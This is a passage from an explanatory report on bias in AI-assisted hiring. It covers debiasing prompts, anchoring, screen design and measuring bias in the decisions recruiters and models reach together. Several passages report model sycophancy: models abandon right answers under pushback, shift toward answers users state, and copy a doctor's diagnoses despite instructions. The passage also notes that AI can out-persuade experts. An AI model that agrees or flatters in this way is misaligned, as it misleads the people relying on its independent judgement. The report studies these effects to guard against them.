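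However, the system prompt also told the model to give answers true to the user's identity, while the user's message only stated that identity. This extra instruction, rather than the position of the text, probably explains part of the effect. The study varied where facts about the user appeared and did not test a debiasing prompt, so it doesn't show where such a prompt works best. It does give the firm a reason to be careful about describing its recruiters in the system prompt.

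*Aligned but Stereotypical?* (2025) provides more direct evidence, though from image generators. Revising the system prompt lowered the bias score from 0.857 to 0.746 in one generator and from 0.859 to 0.804 in another, while rewriting the user's request changed it by less than 0.01 in both. But both Tamkin and colleagues, and Nguyen and Tan, put their debiasing sentences at the end of the question. A firm that copies one of these sentences into its system prompt should test it again there, because the sentence is now in a different position.

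### A setting the recruiter can change

The firm could instead show the instruction next to the advice and offer a few alternatives, such as "no instruction", "equal treatment" and "prefer older applicants". The recruiter then knows which instruction the model is following, and may notice a fault that the firm missed, such as a setting that makes the model recommend everyone over 50.

The danger is that the recruiter can choose the setting after reading the model's answer. Suppose the model rejects the bookkeeper under "equal treatment" and recommends an interview under "prefer older applicants". The recruiter can change the setting or leave it alone depending on whether they like her, and claim either way to have followed the model. If the model's answer depends on the setting for 100 of the 1,000 applications, the recruiter can decide those 100 by personal preference without any override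 appearing in the records. A free-text box would be even riskier, since Ganguli and colleagues warn that people can invert such instructions to produce unethical answers.

The closest user studies of interactive debiasing involve loan decisions and an older kind of model, built from decision trees. In the first of two studies in *Human-in-the-loop Fairness* (Taka, Nakao and colleagues, 2023), 58 people without a background in AI spent 20 minutes marking loan decisions as fair or unfair. They could also change how much weight the model gave to details such as income. The researchers then retrained a separate copy of the model on each person's corrections. To measure fairness, they divided the acceptance rate of the least accepted group by that of the most accepted, so a ratio of 1 means equal rates. Combining everyone's corrections raised the ratio for gender from 0.76 to 0.77, but about a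 quarter of the participants lowered it in their own copy.

These participants could not see the effects of their corrections. In the second study, 66 people saw the fairness measures change after each correction and could undo their most recent correction. The average ratio for gender still got slightly worse. When the researchers combined all the corrections, including the changed weights, the ratio for age fell from 0.68 to 0.53. An earlier study, *Towards Involving End-users in Interactive Human-in-the-loop AI Fairness* (2022), also found that some users made a model less fair, although the changes helped overall.

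One likely reason is that people meant different things by "fair". Before the second study, 31 of the 66 participants said people should get the same treatment whether or not they belong to a legally protected group. Another 25 said protected groups should not be disproportionately disadvantaged, and nine said similar people should be treated alike. Trained recruiters choosing between tested settings might do better than members of the public who have 20 minutes for the task. But recruiters could still disagree about fairness, and the bookkeeper's chances would depend on which one opened her file.

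### Asking the model whether it could be wrong

A recruiter who doubts the rejection can ask the model, "Could you be wrong?" The model might reply that it had assumed an older applicant would struggle with software, and change its recommendation. The recruiter sees both answers and needs no special setting.

The psychologist Hills (2025), in *Could you be wrong*, proposed this question because asking people why they might be mistaken can improve their judgement. He demonstrated it on ChatGPT-4o with three examples, running each more than ten times:

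- The model had to assign words to Sara or John. It gave "home" and "children" to Sara and "management" and "salary" to John. After the question, it said it had followed gender stereotypes.
- The model answered a medical question about a fictional disease as if the disease were real. After the question, it noted that the disease appeared to be fictional.
- The model described the theory that too much choice makes people less satisfied, without mentioning the evidence against it. After the question, it brought up failed replications.

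Hills reports similar results with three other models. But he chose examples in which the first answer was flawed, so an admission of error was always appropriate. He did not test how often the question makes a model abandon a good answer, or compare it with a neutral request such as "tell me more". That comparison matters most for the first example, where the original instructions had forbidden any explanation. He also did not measure whether the question improved people's decisions, which was its aim.

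Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, counted both kinds of change. He gave small open models multiple-choice questions, then told them, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B on two sets of exam questions. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Questions and maximum reply | Right at first | Errors corrected | Right answers abandoned | Change in accuracy (points) |
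|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, 96 tokens | 65.8% | 12.3% | 8.4% | −1.3 |
| MMLU, 1,024 tokens | 66.0% | 43.2% | 13.6% | +5.7 |
| ARC, 1,024 tokens | 85.9% | 49.6% | 3.6% | +3.9 |

The model corrected far more errors when it had room to reason, so the firm should not limit it to a one-line reply. The firm can use the formula for a reviewer's overrides to work out whether the challenge helps overall. If its model is right on 900 of 1,000 applications, challenging every answer would correct 43 errors and spoil 122 right answers at the second row's rates, or correct 50 and spoil 32 at the third row's. These rates come from a small model answering exam questions, so the firm has to measure both rates on old applications. The recruiter can improve the balance of corrections to spoiled answers by challenging only doubtful recommendations, because a smaller share of those are right to begin with.

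Repeating the question may achieve little. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) studied 81 factual errors that Qwen2.5-7B had repeated when asked again. Asking up to three more times fixed two, and starting a new conversation fixed none. Giving the model the right answer fixed 75% to 95%, depending on the phrasing, but models also adopted plausible wrong answers that a user supplied. Lee's models may have corrected more errors because they could reason through four options, whereas Tran asked for short answers to questions that depend on knowing a fact.

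In another of Tran's tests, a retrieved sentence that contained the answer fixed 67% to 76% of persistent errors, and one without it fixed at most 12%. The recruiter should therefore point the model to the certificate on page two. Saying "I think she deserves an interview" could also change the recommendation, but the recruiter wouldn't know from that whether the model had found a good reason.

A follow-up question can introduce bias even if the model's answers are fair. Suppose the model rejects 400 men and 400 women, and reverses a fifth of the rejections the recruiter questions. If the recruiter questions 100 of the men's rejections and only 50 of the women's, 20 men and 10 women get an interview as a result. The recruiter may never notice having questioned men's rejections twice as often.

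### Checking the recruiter's draft

In the fourth arrangement, the recruiter reads the bookkeeper's application first and drafts a decision: "Reject, would not fit in with a young team." The firm has instructed the model to look for reasons that depend on a protected characteristic and for evidence the recruiter overlooked. The model replies that the reason concerns the bookkeeper's age and that she has the payroll certificate. The recruiter can then revise the decision.

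*AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared two assistants in a study where 21 people, most of them experienced investors, managed a simulated portfolio. With one assistant, participants wrote down their plan and reasons, and the model added comments. With the other, they pressed a button to get recommendations. Participants changed course after reading the comments in 23% of their trades with the first assistant, while 45% of their trades with the second came directly from its recommendations. Diversification was slightly better across countries with the comments and slightly better across industries with the recommendations. The study was exploratory, and the researchers did not test whether these differences could be due to chance.

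Participants also took longer with the comments, spending 17.5 minutes on the task, about half of it writing, compared with 8.6 minutes with the recommendations. Even one minute of writing per application would add nearly 17 hours of work for 1,000 applications, so the firm might reserve the check for borderline cases or rejections.

The timing of feedback also matters. Some participants who had worked out a detailed plan ignored criticism, and one admitted looking for sentences that confirmed the strategy. *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025) concludes from the same study that early advice can anchor people, while late feedback may reach them after they have made up their minds. The firm could ask the recruiter for a few notes and a provisional verdict, then show the comments before the recruiter writes a full justification.

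The model may also agree with the draft because the recruiter wrote it. In *Check My Work?* (2025), models shifted towards whichever answer a student mentioned, although more capable models did so less. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) found that when users stated a wrong belief, the share of correct answers fell in five of six settings, by up to 5.2 percentage points. An instruction against sycophancy helped one of the models in that study, but Lee's instruction to Qwen3-4B not to change its answer without a reason made no measurable difference. It is safer to have the model assess the application before it sees the draft, and then comment on any disagreement.

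The firm could also tell the model to argue against every draft. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which a language model playing devil's advocate improved group decisions under some conditions. But a model that objects to everything will also object to sound decisions, and the recruiter may soon stop reading its objections.

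The check is also easy to evade. A recruiter who learns that "young team" triggers a comment can write "limited recent experience" next time. The written reasons would then look better, but the bookkeeper would still be rejected.

### What the prompt means by "fair"

In all four arrangements, somebody has to decide what the model should count as fair. Suppose women hold 20% of the jobs in an occupation, and 600 men and 400 women apply to a firm that can interview 100 people. Suppose also that a recruiter who did not know anyone's sex would choose 70 men and 30 women. The firm could defend a shortlist with 40 women because it matches their share of applicants, 30 because it matches the blind selection, or 20 because it matches their share of jobs in the occupation.

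| Aim | Men interviewed | Women interviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore sex | 70 | 30 |
| Interview men and women at the same rate | 60 | 40 |
| Match the occupation's workforce | 80 | 20 |
| Prefer women until the shortlist is balanced | 50 | 50 |

The pronoun and admission tests by Ganguli and colleagues showed that instructions can push a model towards quite different outcomes. The researchers did not recommend one, because the right aim depends on the context and on local law. Only the first aim in the table is easy to put in a prompt for a model that reads one application at a time. The others depend on the whole shortlist, so the firm would have to apply them when it compares the candidates.

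A firm that copies a debiasing prompt because it scored well also adopts the view of fairness in that prompt, and its recruiters may not notice. One of the best prompts that Tamkin and colleagues tested told the model to decide as if it had not seen any protected characteristics, which rules out deliberately favoring any group. Another explicitly ruled out affirmative action.

### Whether to correct a preference for a disadvantaged group

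Many models favour women or Black applicants, so a prompt that demands equal treatment will often reduce the chances of groups that have faced discrimination. The main argument for correcting the preference is that each applicant should be judged on the application, and a man who loses an interview because of his sex has a legitimate complaint. The preference is also an accident of training. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reports that seven of ten models tested on real résumés were biased against men in at least one of three industries. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o were biased in all three, including healthcare, where women already hold most of the jobs in many countries. A policy meant to help women enter fields that had excluded them would not favour them there.

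On the other hand, treating two applications equally can preserve earlier unfairness. If employers have promoted women less often, a woman's CV will understate her ability, and ignoring her sex will carry that disadvantage into the next job. Ganguli and colleagues accept that favouring a group may be desirable when the decision is meant to correct historical injustice and the law permits it. One could also argue that a model's preference for a group offsets a recruiter's prejudice against it.

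The argument from past injustice supports a preference that the firm has chosen, limited and checked against the law, but gives little support to an accidental preference of unknown size that may change with the next version of the model. The two biases may also affect different people, so that they cancel out in the totals but still treat many individuals unfairly. The firm should therefore remove the accidental preference first. If it then wants to favour a group, it should do so openly and in a form it can measure.

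### Who should hold the dial

Tamkin and colleagues offer their prompts as an adjustable setting because people and governments disagree about positive discrimination. They aimed to let companies, governments and non-profit organisations measure and control what a model does, and did not want to settle the dispute themselves. This is a good argument against leaving the matter to the developer. Without such a setting, the model's decisions still favour some outcomes because of its training, and the firm using it never chose which.

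This argument gives less support to letting each recruiter control the dial. Tamkin and colleagues had organisations in mind, and they also wrote that individual firms should not alone decide whether models make high-stakes decisions. Applicants for the same post can reasonably expect the same standard. A recruiter who adjusts the dial with the bookkeeper's file open knows who will gain, and may be tempted to choose the principle that gives the result they prefer.

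Recruiters are often the first to see a prompt go wrong, so the firm needs their knowledge. A sensible compromise is for a named person at the firm to choose the wording before anyone opens the applications and keep it the same for every applicant to that post. Recruiters can read the wording, report problems and question individual answers, but they cannot change it. If the firm revises the prompt midway, it should rerun the earlier applications with the new wording.

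### What to record

The firm needs a record that shows which instruction produced each recommendation and what happened next. For the bookkeeper, it might look like this.

| Item | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Prompt version | Version 4, saved with the full system prompt |
| Last change | Head of recruitment, 2 March, added age |
| Model version | Exact name, settings and date of use |
| Answer without the debiasing prompt | Reject |
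| Answer with it | Reject |
| Recruiter's follow-up | Pointed out the certificate on page two |
| Revised answer | Interview |
| Recruiter's decision | Interview |

If the recruiter writes a draft first, the record should also include the draft and the model's comments. The answer without the debiasing prompt comes from a separate run, and the recruiter should not see that answer because it could anchor their judgment. If the firm does not want to run every application twice, it can do the separate run for a random sample.

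In this case, the record shows that the recruiter's evidence helped but the debiasing prompt did not. If many entries show the same result, the firm should rewrite the prompt. The firm can also count how often recruiters question rejections of men and of women, to see whether one group gets more second chances.

Neumann and colleagues argue that audits should cover system prompts, but the firm can't save instructions hidden from it. It can instead run the same set of old applications every month, several times each. If the answers shift by more than they normally vary between runs, and the firm's prompt and the model's name haven't changed, the developer or a supplier has probably changed something. The firm should then repeat its matched-pair tests.

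## Showing the model's advice so that a person can judge it

When the recruiter opens the bookkeeper's application, the screen might show the word "reject" at the top, a list of points for and against her, or no advice until the recruiter has entered a decision. Even with the same model, the recruiter's chance of noticing its mistake would differ between these designs.

### Deciding before or after seeing the advice

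In the classic demonstration of anchoring, described in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman showed people a wheel of fortune that stopped at 10 or 65, then asked them what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. Those who saw 10 guessed 25%, and those who saw 65 guessed 45%. The proposed explanation is that people start from the number they are shown and adjust too little from it. A model's recommendation is a more sensible starting point than a number on a wheel, but a recruiter may still adjust too little from it.

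In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of reading order with 278 people and four products from Amazon. Participants rated each product on a five-point scale after reading its description. They then read an AI summary of customer reviews and four of the reviews themselves, in either order, and rated the product after the summary and again after the reviews. The researchers had edited the summaries to be clearly positive or clearly negative. A summary moved the ratings in its own direction by about 0.9 points if people read it before the reviews, and by 0.4 points if they read it afterwards. The reviews had about the same effect in either position, so people could still correct a first impression when they read the original material.

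Participants also seemed to underrate the summaries. They ranked the summary as more helpful than the reviews in 16% of cases, but it influenced their ratings more than the reviews did in 27% to 28% of cases. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because a summary can influence someone without helping them. Still, a firm should not rely on a recruiter's own impression of how much the model affects them.

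*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it matters if doctors see a model's opinion before or after forming their own. The trial involved 70 doctors and a version of GPT-4 with special instructions for diagnosis. One group saw the model's opinion before giving their own. The other group diagnosed each written case first, then pasted their answers into the model and could revise them. In both groups, the model could also compare the two opinions and criticise each diagnosis.

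| Arrangement | Average score | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor without AI | 75% | |
| Model's opinion first | 85% | 631 seconds |
| Doctor's opinion first | 82% | 688 seconds |
| Model alone | 87% | |

The 3-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who saw the model's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). Doctors who decided first took about a minute longer per case, but this difference was statistically significant only after the researchers excluded six doctors who had not followed the instructions. At least 96% of each group enjoyed using the system.

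These results are consistent with the research on anchoring. The model did better on the cases than the doctors did, so being drawn towards its answers would usually have raised their scores. The averages do not show what happened when the model was wrong. Among doctors who decided first, seeing the model's opinion raised the score for the diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lowered it in 12.

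Asking the recruiter for a verdict first also lets the firm measure how much they rely on the model. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) distinguishes four outcomes when a person's first decision and the AI's advice differ.

| First decision | AI's advice | The person keeps the decision | The person changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Correct self-reliance | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Incorrect self-reliance | Correct reliance on the AI |

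If a person's first decision agrees with the model's advice, their final decision can't show whether they relied on that advice. Without a first decision, the firm can't tell whether a recruiter who approved the bookkeeper's rejection deferred to the model's advice or would have rejected her anyway.

If the firm can't spare an extra minute per application, it could hide the advice on a random tenth of the applications until the recruiter has decided. The firm could then measure how much the recruiter relies on the advice, and the recruiter would get some practice deciding without it. This would not prevent the recruiter from anchoring on the advice for the other 900.

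### A recommendation or the evidence for each answer

The model does not have to recommend anything. It could list the evidence that the bookkeeper meets each requirement and the evidence that she does not, and leave the conclusion to the recruiter. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, compared both approaches in an experiment with 290 people in the UK. Participants saw sets of 16 words, some of them misleading, and judged whether a particular theme was present. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of five designs:

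- no AI help
- a yes-or-no recommendation
- a recommendation with an explanation and signs of how uncertain it was
- a recommendation with a tool for exploring other interpretations
- a tool for exploring the evidence and its uncertainty, without a recommendation

The AI help came from GPT-4 and was right 70% of the time. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, so an evaluator who looked only at accuracy would have concluded that the design did not matter.

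Benk and Miller went further by using signal detection theory, which measures separately how well a person distinguishes two kinds of case and how much evidence the person wants before saying "yes". Suppose the recruiter forms an overall impression of each application. Suitable applicants make a better impression on average than unsuitable ones, but the two groups overlap. Sensitivity is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations. The criterion is the recruiter's cut-off for an interview, measured from the midpoint between the averages. It is positive if the recruiter demands strong evidence and negative if weak evidence is enough.

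Let *H* be the share of suitable applicants the recruiter interviews (the hit rate) and *F* the share of unsuitable ones (the false-alarm rate). Then

sensitivity = *Z*(*H*) − *Z*(*F*)

criterion = −½[*Z*(*H*) + *Z*(*F*)]

where *Z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that *Z*(0.50) is 0 and *Z*(0.84) is about 1.

Suppose that 500 of the firm's 1,000 applicants are suitable and that the recruiter's sensitivity is 1.5. The table compares a criterion of +0.17 with one of −0.17.

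| | Strict (+0.17) | Lenient (−0.17) |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants interviewed | 360 | 411 |
| Suitable applicants rejected | 140 | 89 |
| Unsuitable applicants interviewed | 89 | 140 |
| Unsuitable applicants rejected | 411 | 360 |
| Right decisions | 771 | 771 |

The recruiter is right equally often with either cut-off, but the strict one turns away 51 more suitable applicants, while the lenient one leads to 51 more wasted interviews.

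In the experiment, a recommendation alone lowered the criterion by 0.19 compared with no help. Adding the tool for exploring alternatives made little difference (0.21), and adding an explanation and signs of uncertainty increased the shift to 0.34. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation had a criterion 0.09 lower than those without help, a difference that was not statistically significant. Participants who knew more about the task were better at telling the cases apart, but their knowledge did not affect the criterion. Even these participants were members of the public, so the result is weak evidence about experienced recruiters.

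A lower criterion is not necessarily worse. Participants without help had an estimated criterion of 1.16, so they said "yes" only on strong evidence and probably missed many themes. The recommendations moved them closer to the midpoint. For the firm, the effect would also depend on the question the recruiter has to answer. Needing less evidence for "yes" would lead to more interviews if the question is "Interview?" and more rejections if it is "Reject?". The firm should therefore count both kinds of error, and repeat the count after any change to the screen.

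Participants spent an average of 48.5 seconds per decision when they explored the evidence themselves without a recommendation, and 28.9 seconds when they had only a recommendation. Over 1,000 applications, the difference would add up to about five and a half hours.

The model can also argue for both possible answers to a question. *Confirmation bias* tested this in the first of its two experiments, which gave 192 people four two-choice questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. Participants knew that the model was usually but not always right. They answered each question alone, discussed it with the model and then answered again. Half of them read the model's arguments for both answers before the discussion.

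The participants were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after the discussion, but the model alone was right 75% of the time. Reading both arguments did not significantly improve overall accuracy. It did help on the questions the model got wrong, although the researchers had not planned that comparison. Readers of both arguments were also less inclined to move towards the model's answer, and the probabilities they gave were less accurate overall. Somebody who confidently defers to a model that is right three times out of four will give fairly accurate probabilities. Some participants knew they could earn a bonus for questioning the model well, but this made no significant difference.

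Showing a person two options without arguments may not be enough. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports that showing people a model's two leading answers to 122 low-confidence questions improved their accuracy when the model was right, but brought no meaningful gain when it was wrong. The same imbalance did not appear when people worked on smaller parts of the problem without seeing the model's answers. At the firm, the recruiter could answer "Does this CV show experience with the payroll program?" before seeing any overall verdict.

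### Reasons, sources and confidence

A reason helps the recruiter only if it is easy to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reviews five experiments with 731 people, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task without help. It also cites evidence that explanations can make people more likely to accept a wrong recommendation. The recruiter can check "She has no payroll certificate" in seconds if the screen shows the second page of the CV. The recruiter would have to read the whole application to check "She lacks initiative", and might still not know. Matched-pair tests have shown that even a true, neutral-sounding reason can accompany a biased decision.

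People can also check an answer at length and still be misled. In the second experiment in *Confirmation bias*, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions on the same four subjects over several weeks. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also received a list of points to investigate, which GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer.

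The lists did not help. People with them were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for people without them and 75% for the model. Among the first 67 participants, the lists made performance slightly but significantly worse. Experts later judged that only about 40% of the suggested points would have led a non-expert in a useful direction. A separate group of ten people who researched the questions without AI help also scored 73%, though that group is too small for a firm comparison.

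After researching the question, participants were more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong. The same happened in the later group, although its members earned $15 for each right answer. The researchers suggest that confirming any of the model's claims made people more confident, whether or not the claim settled the question. A recruiter could make the same mistake by confirming that an applicant has a two-year gap in employment and then feeling surer that rejection is right, without checking whether the gap matters.

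*Confirmation bias* also re-examines a more hopeful 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a model did better than either did alone. On factual questions, people who exchanged more than one round of messages with the model were less likely to be right. Harder questions may have led to longer conversations, so this pattern does not prove that questioning the model was harmful. People may have succeeded simply by answering the questions they knew and deferring to the model on the rest. That strategy becomes less useful as models learn more, because it depends on what people already know. The firm's recruiter still has some of this knowledge, such as which requirements the department no longer cares about.

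Showing the steps behind an answer can make people more sceptical without making them better judges. In *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025), participants who saw an AI system's intermediate steps became less confident after checking its advice. The researchers describe this as a more critical attitude, but participants' trust did not match how well the system performed. A recruiter who became more sceptical in general would override more of the model's right answers as well as more of its wrong ones.

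Sources help only if people look at them. Wang and colleagues suggest linking each claim in a summary to the reviews that support it, but they cite research in which people who saw an AI summary of search results were less likely to click on links. Instead of linking to the application, the firm could show the relevant lines beside each reason, which would make a reason with no supporting line easy to notice.

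The screen could also show the model's confidence. A figure of 80% is useful if about 80% of the recommendations that carry it are right. The firm can check this on old applications with agreed answers. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which showing a model's confidence helped people judge when to trust it. But Benk and Miller found the largest shift in the criterion when people saw both an explanation and signs of uncertainty. Because the two appeared together, it is unclear from the experiment whether showing uncertainty helped or made matters worse.

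### Making the reviewer slow down

A cognitive forcing function is a feature that makes people think before they can proceed. Medicine and aviation used the idea first, as checklists and pauses before a diagnosis. In 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos applied it to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. According to *AI Watchdog*, withholding information or making people commit to an answer before they saw the recommendation reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did. But people often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome, as Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) note in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*.

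Later results have been mixed. *AI Watchdog* describes a study in which 373 people made decisions about the risk of violence in psychiatry. Three such features failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, and they worked least well for people who do not enjoy demanding thought. Features that ask for more thinking may therefore be least useful to the reviewers who most need to slow down.

Ghosh and colleagues tested the method on longer model output. They had 214 people review plans and drafts that GPT-4o had written for five writing tasks. The researchers had put a mistake, such as a missing or illogical step, into three of the plans, and the draft based on each of those plans repeated it. One group answered short questions about the assumptions behind the plan, another considered what would happen if an important step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

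The group that examined assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, and the group that imagined changes accepted the most. These two groups differed statistically significantly from each other, but neither differed significantly from the group with no exercise. The paper recommends questions about assumptions, but its results are too unstable to support much confidence in such questions. After the researchers adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the group that examined assumptions had lower odds of giving accurate feedback than the group with no exercise.

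People also misjudged which exercise worked, rating the combination as the most helpful although it did not significantly reduce over-reliance. A firm that chose its screen based on recruiters' preferences could easily pick one that does little to reduce over-reliance. Overall mental workload was similar in all four groups, so the exercises were not especially tiring, at least over five tasks.

Questions about the advice may be more promising. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), people first worked with ordinary AI support and then with an additional aid. When the AI asked them reflective questions, they became more likely to follow its right suggestions and less likely to follow its wrong ones. Feedback from a person had little effect. At the firm, the question might be "Which line of the CV supports this rejection?", since the recruiter cannot answer it without opening the file. Answering it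 1,000 times would probably become routine, so the firm could ask it only for rejections or when the recruiter's first verdict differs from the model's.

### A model that argues well or agrees too easily

A recruiter who asks the model to justify its advice can't treat a convincing argument as proof that the advice is right. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that conversational AI can be more persuasive than human experts.

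The recruiter has no settled opinion of an applicant they have never met, so they may be easier to persuade than someone defending a long-held view. The firm can limit how much the model persuades them by requiring a fixed format, such as two facts for the applicant and two against, each with the line from the application that supports it.

A model that agrees too readily causes the opposite problem. The trial by Everett and colleagues found signs of this, even though the researchers had told the model to ignore the doctor's answers when forming its own opinion. They examined 29 cases in which the model saw the doctor's three diagnoses first and 29 in which it gave its opinion first. The model's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of the first group and 3% of the second.

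This makes agreement less informative than it looks. Suppose the recruiter is right 80% of the time, the model is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. If they agree on a yes-or-no decision, the probability that they are right is

(0.8 × 0.9)/(0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1) = 97%.

If the model copies the recruiter in half of the cases, the probability falls to 87%. If it always copies the recruiter, the probability is 80%, the same as without the model. The recruiter would see the same message of agreement every time.

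The firm can keep the recruiter and the model from anchoring each other by having the model assess each application in a separate conversation, storing the result, and showing it only after the recruiter has entered a verdict. They may still make the same mistakes for other reasons.

### Recruiters who feel in control

Even a recruiter who decides before seeing a model's advice may be using criteria that a model wrote. Surati, Bellini and Black (2026), in *Resume-ing Control*, interviewed 22 recruiting professionals in the United States about their use of generative AI. Most felt that they alone controlled their hiring decisions, yet they described using AI to write job descriptions, interview questions and scoring guides, and to summarise what candidates had said. The researchers call AI an "invisible architect" because it shaped the decision before the recruiter made it.

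One recruiter said she did not need to double-check the candidates her system filtered out. Another used an AI agent that approved 15% of candidates. She moved them to the next stage "almost blindly", but still felt in control because she was responsible for the result. A third attached AI interview summaries to candidates' files and said people rarely went back to the transcripts.

The researchers did not observe any hiring decisions, so the interviews cannot show that AI made those decisions worse. The sample was also small, and most of the people invited did not respond. But the recruiters' accounts fit the finding by Wang and colleagues that people underrate the influence of AI summaries, so feeling in control is weak evidence that a person is judging independently.

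Distrust of AI did not always lead to better judgements either. Some recruiters had become suspicious of applications that looked too polished, and relied more on instinct and cultural fit. Surati and colleagues warn that this could bring the recruiter's own biases back into the decision. The recruiter who thought the bookkeeper "would not fit in with a young team" was judging independently of the model, but unfairly. The firm's recruiters should therefore agree on job-related criteria before opening any applications, and write the scoring guide themselves before asking a model to improve it.

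## Measuring bias in the decision the person and the model reach together

A debiasing prompt can remove every difference from the model's recommendations and still leave the firm with an unfair shortlist, because the recruiter chooses which recommendations to follow. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that they measured the model's decisions but not how those would affect the decisions of a person using it. They also warn that putting a person in the loop is not a sufficient safeguard by itself. The firm's matched-pair tests have the same limitation if they measure only the model's answers.

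### Fair advice and an unfair shortlist

Suppose 400 of the firm's applicants belong to group A and 400 to group B, and the two groups are equally qualified. With the debiasing prompt, the model recommends interviewing half of each group. The recruiter then follows its advice more readily for some applicants than for others.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Model recommends "interview" | 200 | 200 |
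| Recruiter agrees and interviews | 190 (95%) | 170 (85%) |
| Model recommends "reject" | 200 | 200 |
| Recruiter interviews anyway | 30 (15%) | 10 (5%) |
| Total interviewed | 220 (55%) | 180 (45%) |

The model's discrimination score is zero, but the score for the joint decision is −0.40 for group B. The recruiter could cause this unintentionally by looking a little harder for a reason to give someone from group A a chance.

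The usual statistics on overrides would not reveal the problem, because the recruiter overrode the model 40 times in each group, or 10% of the time. In group A, 30 of the 40 overrides helped the applicant, and in group B only 10 did. To detect this difference, the firm has to count overrides separately by group and direction.

A short formula shows where a gap comes from. For each group, let

- *m* be the share of applicants the model recommends,
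- *k* be the share of "interview" recommendations the recruiter accepts, and
- *r* be the share of "reject" recommendations the recruiter overturns.

The share of the group that gets an interview is *mk* + (1 − *m*)*r*. Subtracting group B's share from group A's and rearranging gives

gap = *f*(*m*ᴬ − *m*ᴮ) + *M*(*k*ᴬ − *k*ᴮ) + (1 − *M*)(*r*ᴬ − *r*ᴮ),

where *M* is the average of *m* for the two groups and *f* is the average of *k* − *r*. The part with *f* is the model's own gap, reduced because the recruiter does not always follow the advice. The rest comes from the recruiter. In the example the model contributes nothing, the unequal acceptance of "interview" contributes 5 points, and the unequal rescue of rejected applicants contributes another 5.

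Correcting the model's bias can even widen the gap in interview rates. Suppose that without the debiasing prompt the model recommended 45% of group A and 55% of group B, and that the recruiter's override rates were the same. The firm would then have interviewed 51% of group A and 49% of group B. The prompt removes the model's 10-point bias, but the gap in interviews grows from 2 points to 10 because the model's bias had offset most of the recruiter's. The firm should still correct the overrides rather than keep a biased model to offset them, but it needs figures for the joint decision to detect the problem.

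This calculation assumes that the recruiter treats the corrected advice the same way as the uncorrected advice. That may be false, and only an experiment with people can test it.

### The four-fifths rule

Employers in the United States often check selection rates with the four-fifths rule. They divide a group's selection rate by the highest rate of any group, and treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. In the example the ratio is 45/55, or 0.82, so the shortlist passes. It would have failed if the recruiter had interviewed five fewer people from group B.

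The rule does not account for the number of applicants. With 400 people in each group, chance alone would produce a gap of 10 points or more about once in 200 times, so the firm has good evidence of a real difference even though it passes. If it had interviewed 11 of 20 people from group A and 8 of 20 from group B, the ratio would be 0.73 and the firm would fail, although chance often produces a gap of that size in groups that small. The firm should calculate the statistical uncertainty as well as the ratio.

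A process can also fail overall even if it passes at every stage. If the final interviews also have a ratio of 0.82, applicants from group B are 0.67 times as likely as those from group A to get the job.

The rule comes from federal guidelines on employee selection, which several US agencies adopted in 1978 and are now withdrawing. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission submitted a final rule for review on October 16, 2026 that would rescind the interpretive parts of its version, according to The National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026). Employers could still face claims over practices that disproportionately exclude a group, because the Civil Rights Act creates that liability. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, a study of recruiters in Denmark, treat the ratio as a rule of thumb and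 warn that it may not suit the European Union. The ratio is still a convenient summary, but passing the test does not show that a process is fair.

### Judges and risk scores in Kentucky

Judges overrode advice selectively long before anyone used language models for hiring. Tamkin and colleagues cite the economist Alex Albright's work on bail in Kentucky as an example of research on people's decisions. After an arrest, a judge there decides whether the defendant must put up money to leave jail before trial. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes the points system that the state used from March 2011 to help judges decide. It had 12 yes-or-no questions about things like past convictions and missed court dates. A new charge while another case was pending added 7 of the possible 24 points. Judges saw only whether the total meant low risk (0 to 5), moderate risk (6 to 13) or high risk (14 to 24).

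In June 2011, a new law recommended that judges set no money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. The scoring method stayed the same, so Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, could separate the effect of a recommendation from that of a prediction. Albright compared decisions before and after the law for defendants just below 14 points, who got the new lenient recommendation, and those at 14 or just above, who did not. The law also required judges to consider the risk level, but they had already done so in about 80% of cases. After allowing for this, Albright found that the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in cases near the cut-off.

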